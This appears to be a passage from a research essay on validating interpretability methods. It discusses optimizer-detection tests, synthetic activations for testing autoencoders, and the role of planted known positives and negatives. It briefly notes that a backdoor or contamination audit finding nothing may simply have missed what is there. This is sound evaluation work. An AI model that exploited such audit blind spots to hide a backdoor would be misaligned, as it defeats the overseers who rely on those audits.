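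For the last part, researchers could change the objective from 2a − b to 2b − a. The options in the example would then score 0, −1 and 2, so the network should return the third position. It should choose the best option under the new objective on all 729 inputs, and similar changes to other components should not have this effect.

A detector that meets only the first two conditions may be detecting something that accompanies the optimizer rather than the optimizer itself. One that meets all three can find explicit selection in small networks. The Sokoban network would be a useful further test, but a failure would be hard to interpret because researchers disagree about whether that network is an optimizer.

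### The case for artificial benchmarks

The strongest argument for artificial benchmarks is that failure on an easy case is informative. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations, each a vector of 100 numbers combining about 20 of 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features, although all four explained about 71% of the variance, which looks like a reasonable result. Nobody could have discovered this failure on a real language model, because the true features are unknown.

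The same experiment shows why success is weaker evidence. The fourth type recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, but 43% in the more realistic version.

A failure can also come from an artifact, such as the small gradients in the InterpBench models. But researchers could discover that problem because they knew the right answer and could investigate why a method missed it.

Known positives are also needed to interpret a test that finds nothing, because an audit that reports no contamination or no backdoor may have been unable to detect it. *CleanScore* planted contamination to measure how much its audit would miss.

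Finally, we need known negatives to turn a detector's score into a decision and to estimate its false-alarm rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on 200 independent controls, we can say with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below about 1.5%. But that bound holds only for networks that resemble the controls, so we can't use a benchmark of only compiled models to estimate how often the detector would raise a false alarm on trained ones.
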